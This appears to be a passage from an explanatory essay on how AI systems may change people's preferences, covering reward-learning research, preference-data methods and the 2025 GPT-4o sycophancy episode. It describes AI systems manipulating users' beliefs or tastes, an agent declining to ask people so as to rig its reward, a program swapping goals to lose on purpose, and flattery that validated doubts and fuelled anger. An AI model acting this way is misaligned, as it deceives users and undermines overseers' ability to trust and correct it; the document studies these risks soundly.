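Even a fixed scorer can give the system a reason to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't writing, but an AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. Under the initial objective, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one because that is what he originally wanted, even though he now scores every step at −10. The assistant changes his preferences only as a side effect of giving him the outcome he originally wanted. The natural-shift objective fails in the same way here, because without the assistant Derek would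 have gone on wanting to be a poet.

The assistant's recommendation has some justification, because Derek said he wanted poetry more than happiness, and people do accept misery for the sake of an ambition. But an assistant with the initial objective would recommend the same thing however miserable he became and however long it lasted. It would disregard any change of mind, even one that came from learning what pursuing poetry is like.

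### How far ahead the system looks

In Bob's case, the incentive to influence appears only when the planning horizon is three steps, which suggests making systems short-sighted. But Carroll and colleagues find that the horizon matters in three ways, not all of which favor a shorter one.

A shorter horizon is safer for two reasons. A system that plans for ten steps during training can't discover a method of persuasion that needs twenty. Influence may also be possible but not worth the initial loss, as with Bob over two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a simple class of cases, where nothing happens by chance and a person who has changed can't change back. In these cases, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive if the system can reach a higher average real-time score after changing the person than it can without changing them.

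But a system with a short horizon can also fail to count the damage its influence does. Suppose the assistant can describe dinner honestly, which scores 6, or oversell it, which scores 8 tonight but makes Leo so distrustful that every later dinner scores 3. An assistant that considers only tonight will oversell. One that plans two nights ahead will plan to be honest tonight and oversell tomorrow, for a total of 14. If it makes a new two-night plan each evening, it will never oversell, because each plan postpones the overselling to the next night. Clickbait works like the oversold dinner, and according to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. But a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover slower strategies, such as building a habit that the user can't break. How far real recommenders do this is still an open question.

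It can also be hard to tell how short-sighted a system is. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that picks one video at a time but predicts the length of the user's whole session. If the developer repeatedly deploys it, collects data and retrains it, and its predictions are good enough, it will converge on the same behaviour as a system that plans the whole session, because the measure it predicts covers the whole session.

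### Only what every view accepts

ParetoUD avoids picking a scorer at all. Its first requirement is *unambiguous desirability*: by every view the person could come to hold, the policy must do at least as well as doing nothing. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

The system must choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better according to one view without being worse according to another.

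The rule allows some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could encourage either. Whichever career Taylor takes up will later seem to Taylor the better choice. But all the possible Taylors agree that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. ParetoUD also never compares the size of one view's scores with another's, so the trick with bigger numbers doesn't work on it.

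The drawback is that any view a person could reach is enough to rule out a policy, however strange the view or however unlikely the person is to reach it. Bob's original view rules out the conspiracy theories, and Diana's view when tired rules out the nudge. If some sequence of menus could make Leo hate all vegetables, that possible dislike could rule out serving him carrots today. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing will often be the only policy left, and suggest that in such cases developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

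That advice is reasonable for a system that nobody needs yet, but it helps less with an assistant already in use, because "doing nothing" is then hard to define. The assistant might order nothing, repeat last week's order or hand the shopping back to Ruth, and each would affect what Leo gets used to. If doing nothing means that Leo goes hungry, almost any menu will be acceptable by comparison.

### A learning process the system can't steer

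*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its reward function while acting, so that its actions can affect what it learns.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. A banker's career earns a reward of 10 and a doctor's earns 1, and the child adopts whichever goal the parent names. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. They call this kind of learning process *riggable*. Suppose that asking the mother also loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking the father would have been better judged by either goal.

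A riggable learning process can also give an agent a reason not to ask people about their preferences. In one of their simulations, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent could predict this. As long as it asked nobody, its learning process treated the two careers as equally likely, so it went straight for the money. It expected a score of 4.9 but earned −0.1 by the standard the parents would have given it. An assistant that suspects Leo still prefers stew, but scores better on noodles, has the same reason not to ask him.

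A process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does changes, on average, which reward function it ends up with. An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to make its own side win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of each goal is still one half, so the process is unriggable, but the program will swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. A process meets the stronger condition of being *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover and can't alter.

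Armstrong and colleagues show how to give any learning process this property by using a counterfactual. Suppose an agent must maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write the reward itself, but it would gain nothing by doing so if it instead had to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if the agent had never been switched on. In the household, the assistant would be told to serve the tastes that Leo would have had in June if it had never arrived.

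This removes the assistant's reason to change Leo's tastes, but it defers entirely to whatever would have shaped them otherwise. Without the assistant, he might have eaten mostly toast, or come to love noodles because of a supermarket's advertisements. It is also hard to find out what he would have wanted. The best evidence comes from trials that take a system away from randomly chosen people. *Constructive Alignment* describes one such trial before the 2018 elections in the United States, in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Such a trial estimates the average effect on a group, so it can't show what Leo in particular would have come to want.

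Armstrong and colleagues note that if people can modify the learning process while the system runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable, so making it uninfluenceable takes a great deal of rigorous work in advance. Fixing the process in advance conflicts with the regular corrections that protect people from a faulty score. The approach also assumes that there is a fact about what Leo wants, which the system can discover. If his preference forms only as he deals with the assistant, the counterfactual Leo may have had no preference about the matter.

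### No credit for changed tastes

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes letting the system act normally but removing the reward for one kind of effect. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Its main example is a user's preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt don't want to specify which preferences people ought to have, and they think ranking preferences may itself be unethical.

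Their method scores an action by the reward it would bring if it had all its usual effects except those that pass through the delicate part. If $Z_a$ stands for Leo's tastes after action $a$, and $\bar{a}$ is a default action, the system maximises

$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad U(a, Z_a).$$

Suppose the assistant is choosing tonight's dinner with next week's in mind. Stew scores 6 tonight and leaves Leo's tastes alone, so next week's dinner scores 6 too. Noodles score only 4 tonight, but eating them gets him to like a dish that the shop delivers cheaply, so next week's dinner scores 9. Under an ordinary objective that adds the two scores, the assistant chooses noodles, 13 to 12. Under the path-specific objective with stew as the default, it scores next week's dinner by the tastes Leo would have had after stew. That dinner then scores 6 in both cases, and the assistant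 chooses stew, 12 to 10.

The assistant no longer has an incentive to change Leo's tastes, but it has no incentive to protect them either. If noodles scored 7 tonight because of a discount, it would choose them by 13 to 12, and his tastes would change just as much. Farquhar and colleagues say that such side effects can be systematic. They rely on preferences being *stable*, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

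Leo's story is a reason for doubt. As far as anyone knows, nothing in the assistant's score rewarded changing his tastes, but they changed. Carroll and colleagues think that many real settings fail the stability condition, and they point to the simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' own paper. A simulation can show that the condition may fail, but it can't establish how stable real people are. Farquhar and colleagues say that proving a system meets the condition is an open challenge.

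The two groups also mean different things by "incentive". Farquhar and colleagues count only cases where changing the person is a means to a higher score, while Carroll and colleagues also count cases where the best policy changes the person as a by-product. The narrower definition is better for deciding whether a system manipulates people, since manipulation normally involves aiming at an effect. The wider one seems more useful to someone who wants to know whether a system will change who they are over the next year.

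In practice, experiments can also measure these path-specific effects only within a single step, so the developer needs a causal model of how tastes form. If the model is wrong about which effects pass through Leo's tastes, the system will still get credit for some of those effects.

### Asking again

A developer could avoid much of this theory by asking people to agree to the influence, and asking again as their preferences change. In January the assistant could tell Leo that it plans to introduce new dishes and that he may come to like them, then ask him every month whether he wants this to continue.

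Renewed consent is hard to rely on because each answer reflects the person's preferences at the time. Bob would gladly renew his consent to conspiracy theories. If only the latest answer counts, renewed consent fails in the same way as the final objective, and if only the first counts, it leads to lock-in. Requiring both is safer, because Bob would have refused at the start. But people often can't judge in advance what a new way of life will be like. Their answers also depend on when they are asked. Diana would refuse exercise when tired but might agree to it on a quiet Sunday, so choosing to ask her on Sunday already favours one of her states of mind over another.

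Bioethics offers a partial answer. *Constructive Alignment* mentions accounts of informed consent that separate autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness, based on the person's capacity to decide. With this test, the assistant could set aside what Leo agreed to in a fever. The test probably wouldn't rule out Bob's preferences, because he may reason well from false beliefs.

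Consent is more informative if it covers the method as well as the result. Leo might be happy to develop a taste for noodles by eating them with friends, but object to developing it because the assistant had moved stew to the bottom of the menu. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions score actions and outcomes, not the change from one preference to another. They suggest that scoring these changes too would help capture what makes influence legitimate.

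Renewed consent also works better when refusing is easy. If the assistant stopped suggesting noodles for a month before it asked, and kept stew available, Leo's answer would depend less on what he had eaten recently. But a settled taste for noodles would last through the month, whether or not he had acquired it fairly.

### Limits on how a system may change people

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that AI systems inevitably influence preferences, so the task is to govern that influence. In its model, a system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, under five constraints on how it does so. The system can only estimate that well-being.

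- *Inner coherence* limits the conflict that the system creates between a person's layers of preference, such as immediate wants and long-term commitments.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how much the person would regret the whole course of events, judging by the preferences they have at the end.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far their preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
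- *Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences don't increase, on average.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* tells the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

These constraints can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana about anything. The model can draw this distinction because it specifies which beliefs are true, which the DR-MDP did not. Someone must therefore judge what is true, and the paper advises caution where reliable evidence is limited.

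Reflective endorsement couldn't protect Bob on its own, because it relies on the judgment of the altered Bob. It also wouldn't do much for Leo, who is happy with his noodles, holds no false beliefs about them and feels no inner conflict. Only bounded influence is likely to rule out what the assistant did, and that depends on where the limits are set.

The formulas for those limits have some odd results. One limit is meant to control the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline at each moment. With a cap of 10 points, the assistant could move Leo's tastes by 9 points overnight, while a drift of 11 points over ten years would break the rule. The other limit adds up the distance over time. A lasting shift of 5 points adds 5 points to the total every week, so it reaches a limit of 100 after 20 weeks even if nothing further changes. Both limits use average preferences,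 so an assistant with an even chance of pushing Leo 10 points towards noodles or 10 points away could count as having no influence on him. A more careful formula could probably fix each of these problems, and the paper presents its mathematics as a starting point.

A harder problem is that large changes aren't always bad. Suppose the assistant shows Daniel accurate information about how farmers keep hens, and he gives up eggs. His beliefs are now more accurate and he may endorse the change, but it could exceed any modest limit on influence. Raising the limit for changes caused by true information would let him learn, but it would also let a system influence him more by choosing which truths to show him and when.

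Choosing a baseline again raises the question of which changes are good or bad. *Constructive Alignment* allows the baseline to vary, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. It also proposes stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so a chatbot that someone confides in every night would have to meet a higher standard than a meal planner. And it accepts that comparison with no intervention is the wrong test when a person's existing course already involves addiction, discrimination or violence. If someone would drink more each year without the system, a limit on its influence would restrict its ability to help them drink less. Making an exception requires somebody to decide which courses are harmful, and people disagree about that. Ruth, for example, would include Daniel's eating bacon.

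## Telling error, disagreement and change apart in the same data

A supermarket that runs the meal assistant asks customers to choose between two weekly menus, A and B. Customers choose A in 60 of 100 comparisons. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, but the data doesn't include who made each one or when.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score $r$ and assumes that people choose A over B with probability

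$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

The scores that best fit a 60% share for A differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. At least three situations could produce that difference.

- *Slips.* Every customer prefers A, but the form is so confusing that they tick the wrong menu 40% of the time.
- *Disagreement.* There are 100 customers, of whom 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake.
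- *Change.* Ten customers answer once in each of ten monthly sessions. All of them prefer A in the first six sessions and B in the last four.

The model learns a score gap of 0.41 in all three cases, so an assistant that maximises the score will always deliver menu A. If customers were making mistakes, this gives all of them what they now want. If they disagree with each other, it satisfies 60% of them, and if they have changed their minds, it satisfies none of them.

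When people share one settled target, their slips can lead to specification error because the data then reflect that target badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that standard reward models are built on the assumption that preferences are always shared in this way.

### What repeated questions show

The developer could learn much more by recording names and dates and asking some questions twice. The table shows how often two answers would conflict.

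| Two answers from | Slips | Disagreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person in one session | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Different people in one session | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| The same person in the first and last sessions | 48% | 0% | 100% |

With slips, two answers conflict when exactly one is wrong, which happens $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$ of the time. Each column has its own pattern, and not many repeats would be needed to see it. If 20 customers answered twice in one session, slips would produce about ten contradictions, and the other two causes would produce none.

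Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove part of this more generally. In their model, the amount of lasting disagreement is twice the gap between how often two people conflict and how often one person contradicts themselves. The gap is zero for the slips and 48 points for the disagreement. They also prove that no test can reliably distinguish such cases using only anonymous choices. Their experiments use only artificial data generated from the model.

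The model assumes that each person's preferences stay the same, and the test can give the wrong result if they change. Suppose the developer pools all ten months of answers from the customers who changed their minds. Answers from different people in randomly chosen months conflict 48% of the time, while nobody contradicts themselves within a session. The developer would therefore conclude from the test that there was a large, lasting disagreement among ten people who agreed with each other every month. Comparing only answers from the same session avoids this error.

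Saravanan and colleagues add the possibility that some customers are indifferent, which a form with two boxes can't record. For example, 20 customers may prefer A while the other 80 don't care and tick a box at random, which also gives A about 60 wins. Delivering A would then disappoint nobody. Adding a "no preference" box can settle how many people are indifferent, which repeating the question can't do.

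People who compare answers for AI developers contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where the same person rated responses to similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the typical person's scores were at least 15 points apart in more than half of those cases. In the PluriHarms dataset, the figure was about a third. The prompts were similar but not identical, so some people may have had good reasons for scoring the responses differently.

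There is also evidence of differences that slips would not easily explain. *Whose Gold?* (2026) studied 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each judged. Its main analysis kept only the 2,885 in which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups still differed substantially. If people slip independently 10% of the time, both members of a pair slip on the same question only 1% of the time, so the filter should remove most slips. The remaining difference doesn't show that the groups have different values, because the experts may know more.

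Slips can also consistently favour one answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in people's state while they work systematically distort their answers. If tired customers tick whichever box comes first, and the form always lists A first, they will choose A again when the developer repeats the question, so repetition alone won't reveal the error. Shuffling the order of the menus exposes the bias because the customers' answers then contradict each other.

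How people reach an answer may provide further clues that a record of their final choices would not contain. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing between them. People who disagreed with others about the choice were more likely to go back and forth between the responses at least twice, which the paper interprets as indecision. People who agreed were more likely to reread in general.

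### The kidney-allocation study

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues used repeated questions to study moral preferences. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient with eight facts, such as the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, and past violent crimes.

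Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 choices each, about two days apart on average. Six choices came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the patients so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. They began with 1,410 participants and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. People who drop out or fail attention checks are probably less careful, so ordinary survey data may be less stable than these results.

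On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They changed their answers least often when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They changed them more often when the facts were more evenly balanced, including on some questions where four facts favoured each patient.

Keswani and colleagues also found more changes among people who took more facts into account and, to a modest extent, among those who took longer to answer. They conclude that the changes aren't just random noise. The results are evidence against slips that affect every question equally, but fixed preferences combined with chance could still explain the effect of difficulty. In the Bradley–Terry model, people choose partly by chance even though their preferences stay the same. If someone picks one patient over another 95% of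 the time, two of their answers to the same question will conflict about 10% of the time. If the choice is closer and they pick the same patient only 70% of the time, this rises to 42%.

A second measure gives somewhat better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions would choose the same patient in 10,000 new comparisons. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. If someone had fixed preferences and slipped at a constant rate, the slips would make the models differ, but by no more after a week than after two days. However, the correlation was only −0.12, and increasing boredom could also produce it.

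The researchers then divided participants at the median on both measures.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | Participants | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began with a more complicated approach |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
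| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many facts and kept changing how much each one counted |

These patterns have more than one explanation. People who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A developer should probably ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that reflects a clearer view. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures may have been reconsidering, or answering more or less at random. They did answer faster than the 55 whose models were stable. Their changing weights are weak evidence of reconsideration, because the researchers' measure adds up the changes between sessions, so it can only rise, even if every change is a slip.

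Unstable participants were also harder to predict. Small neural networks, each trained on one participant's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on all participants' answers, the gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors than the personal models in all four groups.

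Slips make a person's answers about as hard to predict tomorrow as next week. The researchers therefore trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the people who were unstable on both measures, the models' errors clearly increased with the number of questions since training in three of the four tests. In the fourth, the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Some of these participants' preferences may really have changed within about a week, although tiredness could again have contributed.

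Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers often can't tell from choices alone why someone's answers changed, even over several sessions, and need to ask people for their reasons. Their own attempt suggests this will be difficult. They asked participants who finished all five sessions how much each fact had influenced them. The people with the most stable answers gave ratings that matched their choices least well, apparently because they rated many facts as important but relied on only a few. The study also covered only hypothetical decisions by members of the public over a short period, so it provides little evidence about changes as slow as Leo's, which took months.

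### Matching the training to the cause

If people have changed their minds, the developer can give recent answers more weight. Suppose each monthly session counts twice as much as the one before. The last four sessions then carry about 94% of the weight, and the reward model correctly ranks B above A.

If customers were making mistakes, the old answers would be as informative as the new ones. With the same weighting, the 100 comparisons would then give the developer only about as much information as 30 equally weighted ones, and the chance that B came out ahead by luck would rise from about 2% to about 13%.

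Noise-robust training suits slips better because it assumes that people reversed some proportion of the answers by mistake, and corrects for this. But the developer needs to know the slip rate to make the correction, and can't work it out from the file. If customers never tick the wrong menu, 60 wins for A mean that 60% of them prefer A. If they tick the wrong one 25% of the time, the same result means that 70% prefer A, and at 40% it means that they all do. Repeated questions could supply the slip rate, provided that the slips are random and the repeats are close enough together that nobody has changed their mind in between.

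Keswani and colleagues mention methods of both kinds and note that choosing between them requires knowing why people's answers changed. The right choice may also differ from person to person, as their four groups suggest. Neither kind of method is designed to handle disagreement between people. If 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, their recent answers will still be split, and treating the 40 as mistaken would remove their preferences from the data.

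### How reward models combine differences they can't see

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who answered, on what date, in what mood or by what standard. The slips, the disagreement and the change of mind among the supermarket's customers are all examples.

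A standard reward model provably ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, in which every pair of options comes up equally often, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score. Real training only approximates these conditions.

The Borda count agrees with the majority when there are two menus, but can disagree when there are three. Suppose 60% of customers rank the menus A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins a majority vote against either of the others, with 60% each time, and everybody prefers B to C. A menu's Borda points are the sum of its shares of the vote against each of the others.

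| Menu | Share against the other menus | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 against B, 0.6 against C | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 against A, 1.0 against C | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 against A, 0 against B | 0.4 |

B ranks first because its win rates against the other two menus add up to 1.4, compared with 1.2 for A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores predict that A will beat B in only 42% of comparisons, although A won 60% of them. A single score for each menu can't fit all three results, and B's unanimous win over C raises its score above A's.

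B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of customers rank A last. But the supermarket never decided to prefer compromises. The result also depends on including C, a menu that nobody ranks first. Without C, the same customers' answers would have put A ahead by 0.41.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that hidden context does little damage if it adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently. The reward model will then usually rank the options by their average value to people. Ordinary slips may come close to meeting this condition, but differences between people often don't. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes. If 80 students each lose 1 point of value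 by seeing the information and 20 each gain 20 points, the average effect is a gain of 3.2 points per student, but leaving the information out wins 80% of the comparisons.

The comparisons don't record how much the 20 students gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons with hidden context, however many there are.

### Scores with a spread

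Their proposed improvement is *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model predicts a probability distribution over each option's possible scores instead of a single score. One version learns the average and variance (spread) of the scores. Another assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of scores. Both learn from the same anonymous comparisons as an ordinary reward model.

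A model of this kind can fit the results for the three menus almost perfectly. It can give A a wide spread with an average slightly above B's, and give B and C narrow spreads with B's average just above C's. A then beats both of the others about 60% of the time, and B nearly always beats C. The developer can see that a factor missing from the model strongly affects how people judge A.

But the model can't identify the cause of the spread. The spread would be the same if customers permanently disagreed about A, or if they had all loved it for six months and disliked it for the next four. Customers with identical, fixed preferences could also produce it if A contained unfamiliar dishes and they made large errors in guessing how much they would enjoy them. The developer can use the method to choose which option to investigate, but to find the cause they still need to know who gave each answer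 and when, and to ask the same questions more than once.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which people had compared a chatbot's responses, judging half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The measure $r^2$ estimates the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves. With the average-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers combined the two halves without labels showing which criterion people had used, so the method had detected that this information was missing.

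No fixed value of $r^2$ indicates a problem. The version with a fixed set of scores gave 0.53 for the harmlessness comparisons alone, and the other version gave the same figure for the mixture. A developer would have to compare datasets using the same version of the method and know roughly what value is normal.

Developers can also use the spread to make a system more cautious. "Jailbreak" prompts try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of them. For the version with a fixed set of scores, the rate was 32% when the researchers used its average scores, but 13% when they judged each response by a score near the bottom of its predicted range. Using the low score did not make the model less accurate at recognising helpful responses to harmless requests. This approach makes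 sense when an unusually low score signals danger. For the menus, it would favour B over A, which protects the 40% who dislike A but leaves the majority worse off.

### Mistakes that never vary

Repeating a question reveals random slips, because people who slip at random contradict themselves, but it can't distinguish consistent error from disagreement. Suppose 60 customers choose A every time and 40 choose B every time. They might disagree, or all 100 might prefer B if they understood the menus, with 60 of them consistently misreading what A contains. The supermarket would get the same answers in both cases, however often it asked.

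In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that this problem is completely general. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, combined with a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and limitations. Even an observer who knew what someone would do in every possible situation would see only what the two produce together.

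Daniel's weekly bacon orders fit many combinations of preferences and planners, where a planner is a way of turning preferences into actions. He may want bacon and be good at getting what he wants. He may want to avoid bacon but always choose what he wants least. Or he may have no preferences and order bacon automatically. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

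Most people would reject the strange explanations of Daniel's shopping because the ordinary one seems simpler. They would be applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that the principle fails here for two reasons.

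One reason is that reversing an explanation adds almost nothing to its length. Putting a minus sign in front of both Daniel's real wants and his planner in a program describes a person who wants the opposite and plans in reverse, but behaves the same way. The other reason is that an explanation such as "he just does these things" needs little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account also has to say which actions are mistakes, and by how much. A full account of people's biases would have to include, for example, the experimental finding that irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for something, and that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

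They present the claim that realistic accounts are longer as a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of the argument. A critic can reply that a long account may still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. People behave in complicated ways, perhaps because they have wants and pursue them imperfectly. If so, the account that describes those wants could be the most compact one, and "he just does these things" would be slightly longer because it has to describe everything he does.

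Another objection is that the same argument seems to imply that simplicity is no guide in physics, which nobody concludes. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, but they could also write down a useless "law" that lists everything that happens. One answer is that an observer who only wants to predict Daniel's shopping doesn't need to separate his wants from his planner, since every combination makes the same predictions. An assistant meant to help him does, because it should serve his wants and correct his mistakes. This answer is incomplete, because physicists also use their laws to work out what would have happened under other conditions, and a list of events can't support that.

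The problem of reversed wants is harder to answer. A common way to apply Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, or binary digit, in its program. If the two minus signs add one bit each, the reversed explanation is still a quarter as likely as the original, which is a lot for the idea that Daniel wants the opposite of everything he pursues.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a small number of *normative assumptions*, with enough data, might still be sufficient to learn what people want. These are assumptions that don't come from observation alone. People must share some of them, because they regularly judge each other's wants and mistakes and their judgements often agree. The table of repeated answers above relies on one such assumption, that customers who contradict themselves within a few minutes have made a mistake rather than changed their minds twice.

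Looking inside the decision process may also help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand would beat it, but Bob has been playing as if he has it. Alice stays in the game. She may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confident manner. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, an observer might be able to tell from her code whether she had calculated the odds or studied Bob's behaviour. Even then, the observer would have to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" means what its name suggests, and a human brain has no such labels.

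The easiest way to tell these apart in people is to ask them. The assistant could show Leo his orders from January and June and ask whether the later ones were mistakes, a change of taste or something he never cared about. His answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted, so the assistant must assume that people can usually recognise their own mistakes and will say so. That assumption is plausible for a wrongly ticked box but less safe for questions about values, because what people say they value can depend on the order of the questions.

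## Where the kinds mix, and what the wrong remedy does

In April 2025 OpenAI tested several versions of ChatGPT on a small share of its users and released the one those users liked best. Three days later the company began withdrawing that version because it flattered people too much. When OpenAI removed the underlying model, GPT-4o, that August, some users protested that they had lost a friend. Specification error, value disagreement and preference change could each explain part of this episode.

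### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

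*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In a trial, people preferred the answers from a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway, many users complained immediately, and the company returned to a version from late March, called GG.

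OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that GG flattered people too. The company kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The users who protested in August were therefore defending a model that had shown some of the same fault as the withdrawn update.

### Which kind was it?

The April update fits specification error best. Thumbs-up ratings were a proxy for good answers, and rewarding them produced answers that users liked but OpenAI didn't want. The company's Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, and some testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. So OpenAI didn't invent the target afterwards, which was Großmann's worry about such claims. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed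 only the new thumbs-up signal.

One could object that OpenAI also wanted people to come back, and HH did well by that standard. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That would make return visits another proxy for usefulness, although a business has other reasons to want daily users.

The April events might also reflect a disagreement, since the people in the trial liked HH and the most vocal users hated it. The two groups may have had different tastes, or they may have had the same taste but seen different amounts of flattery, which can be pleasant in one answer but tiresome after a weekend. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, fits the second explanation because it blames too much attention to short-term feedback. It doesn't report whether the people in the trial later changed their minds.

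The disagreement is clearer from August onwards. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. After users protested, it restored GPT-4o within days. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Of those that made a specific demand, 21% opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, such as this switching. These users were telling OpenAI what they wanted, so it didn't need better information about their preferences.

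OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. The share was presumably higher among those who could choose GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it for paying users.

Preference change is the hardest explanation to test. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Of the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said it had no equivalent replacement. Neither collection represents users in general. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu classified posts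 with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, and hasn't finished checking its reliability.

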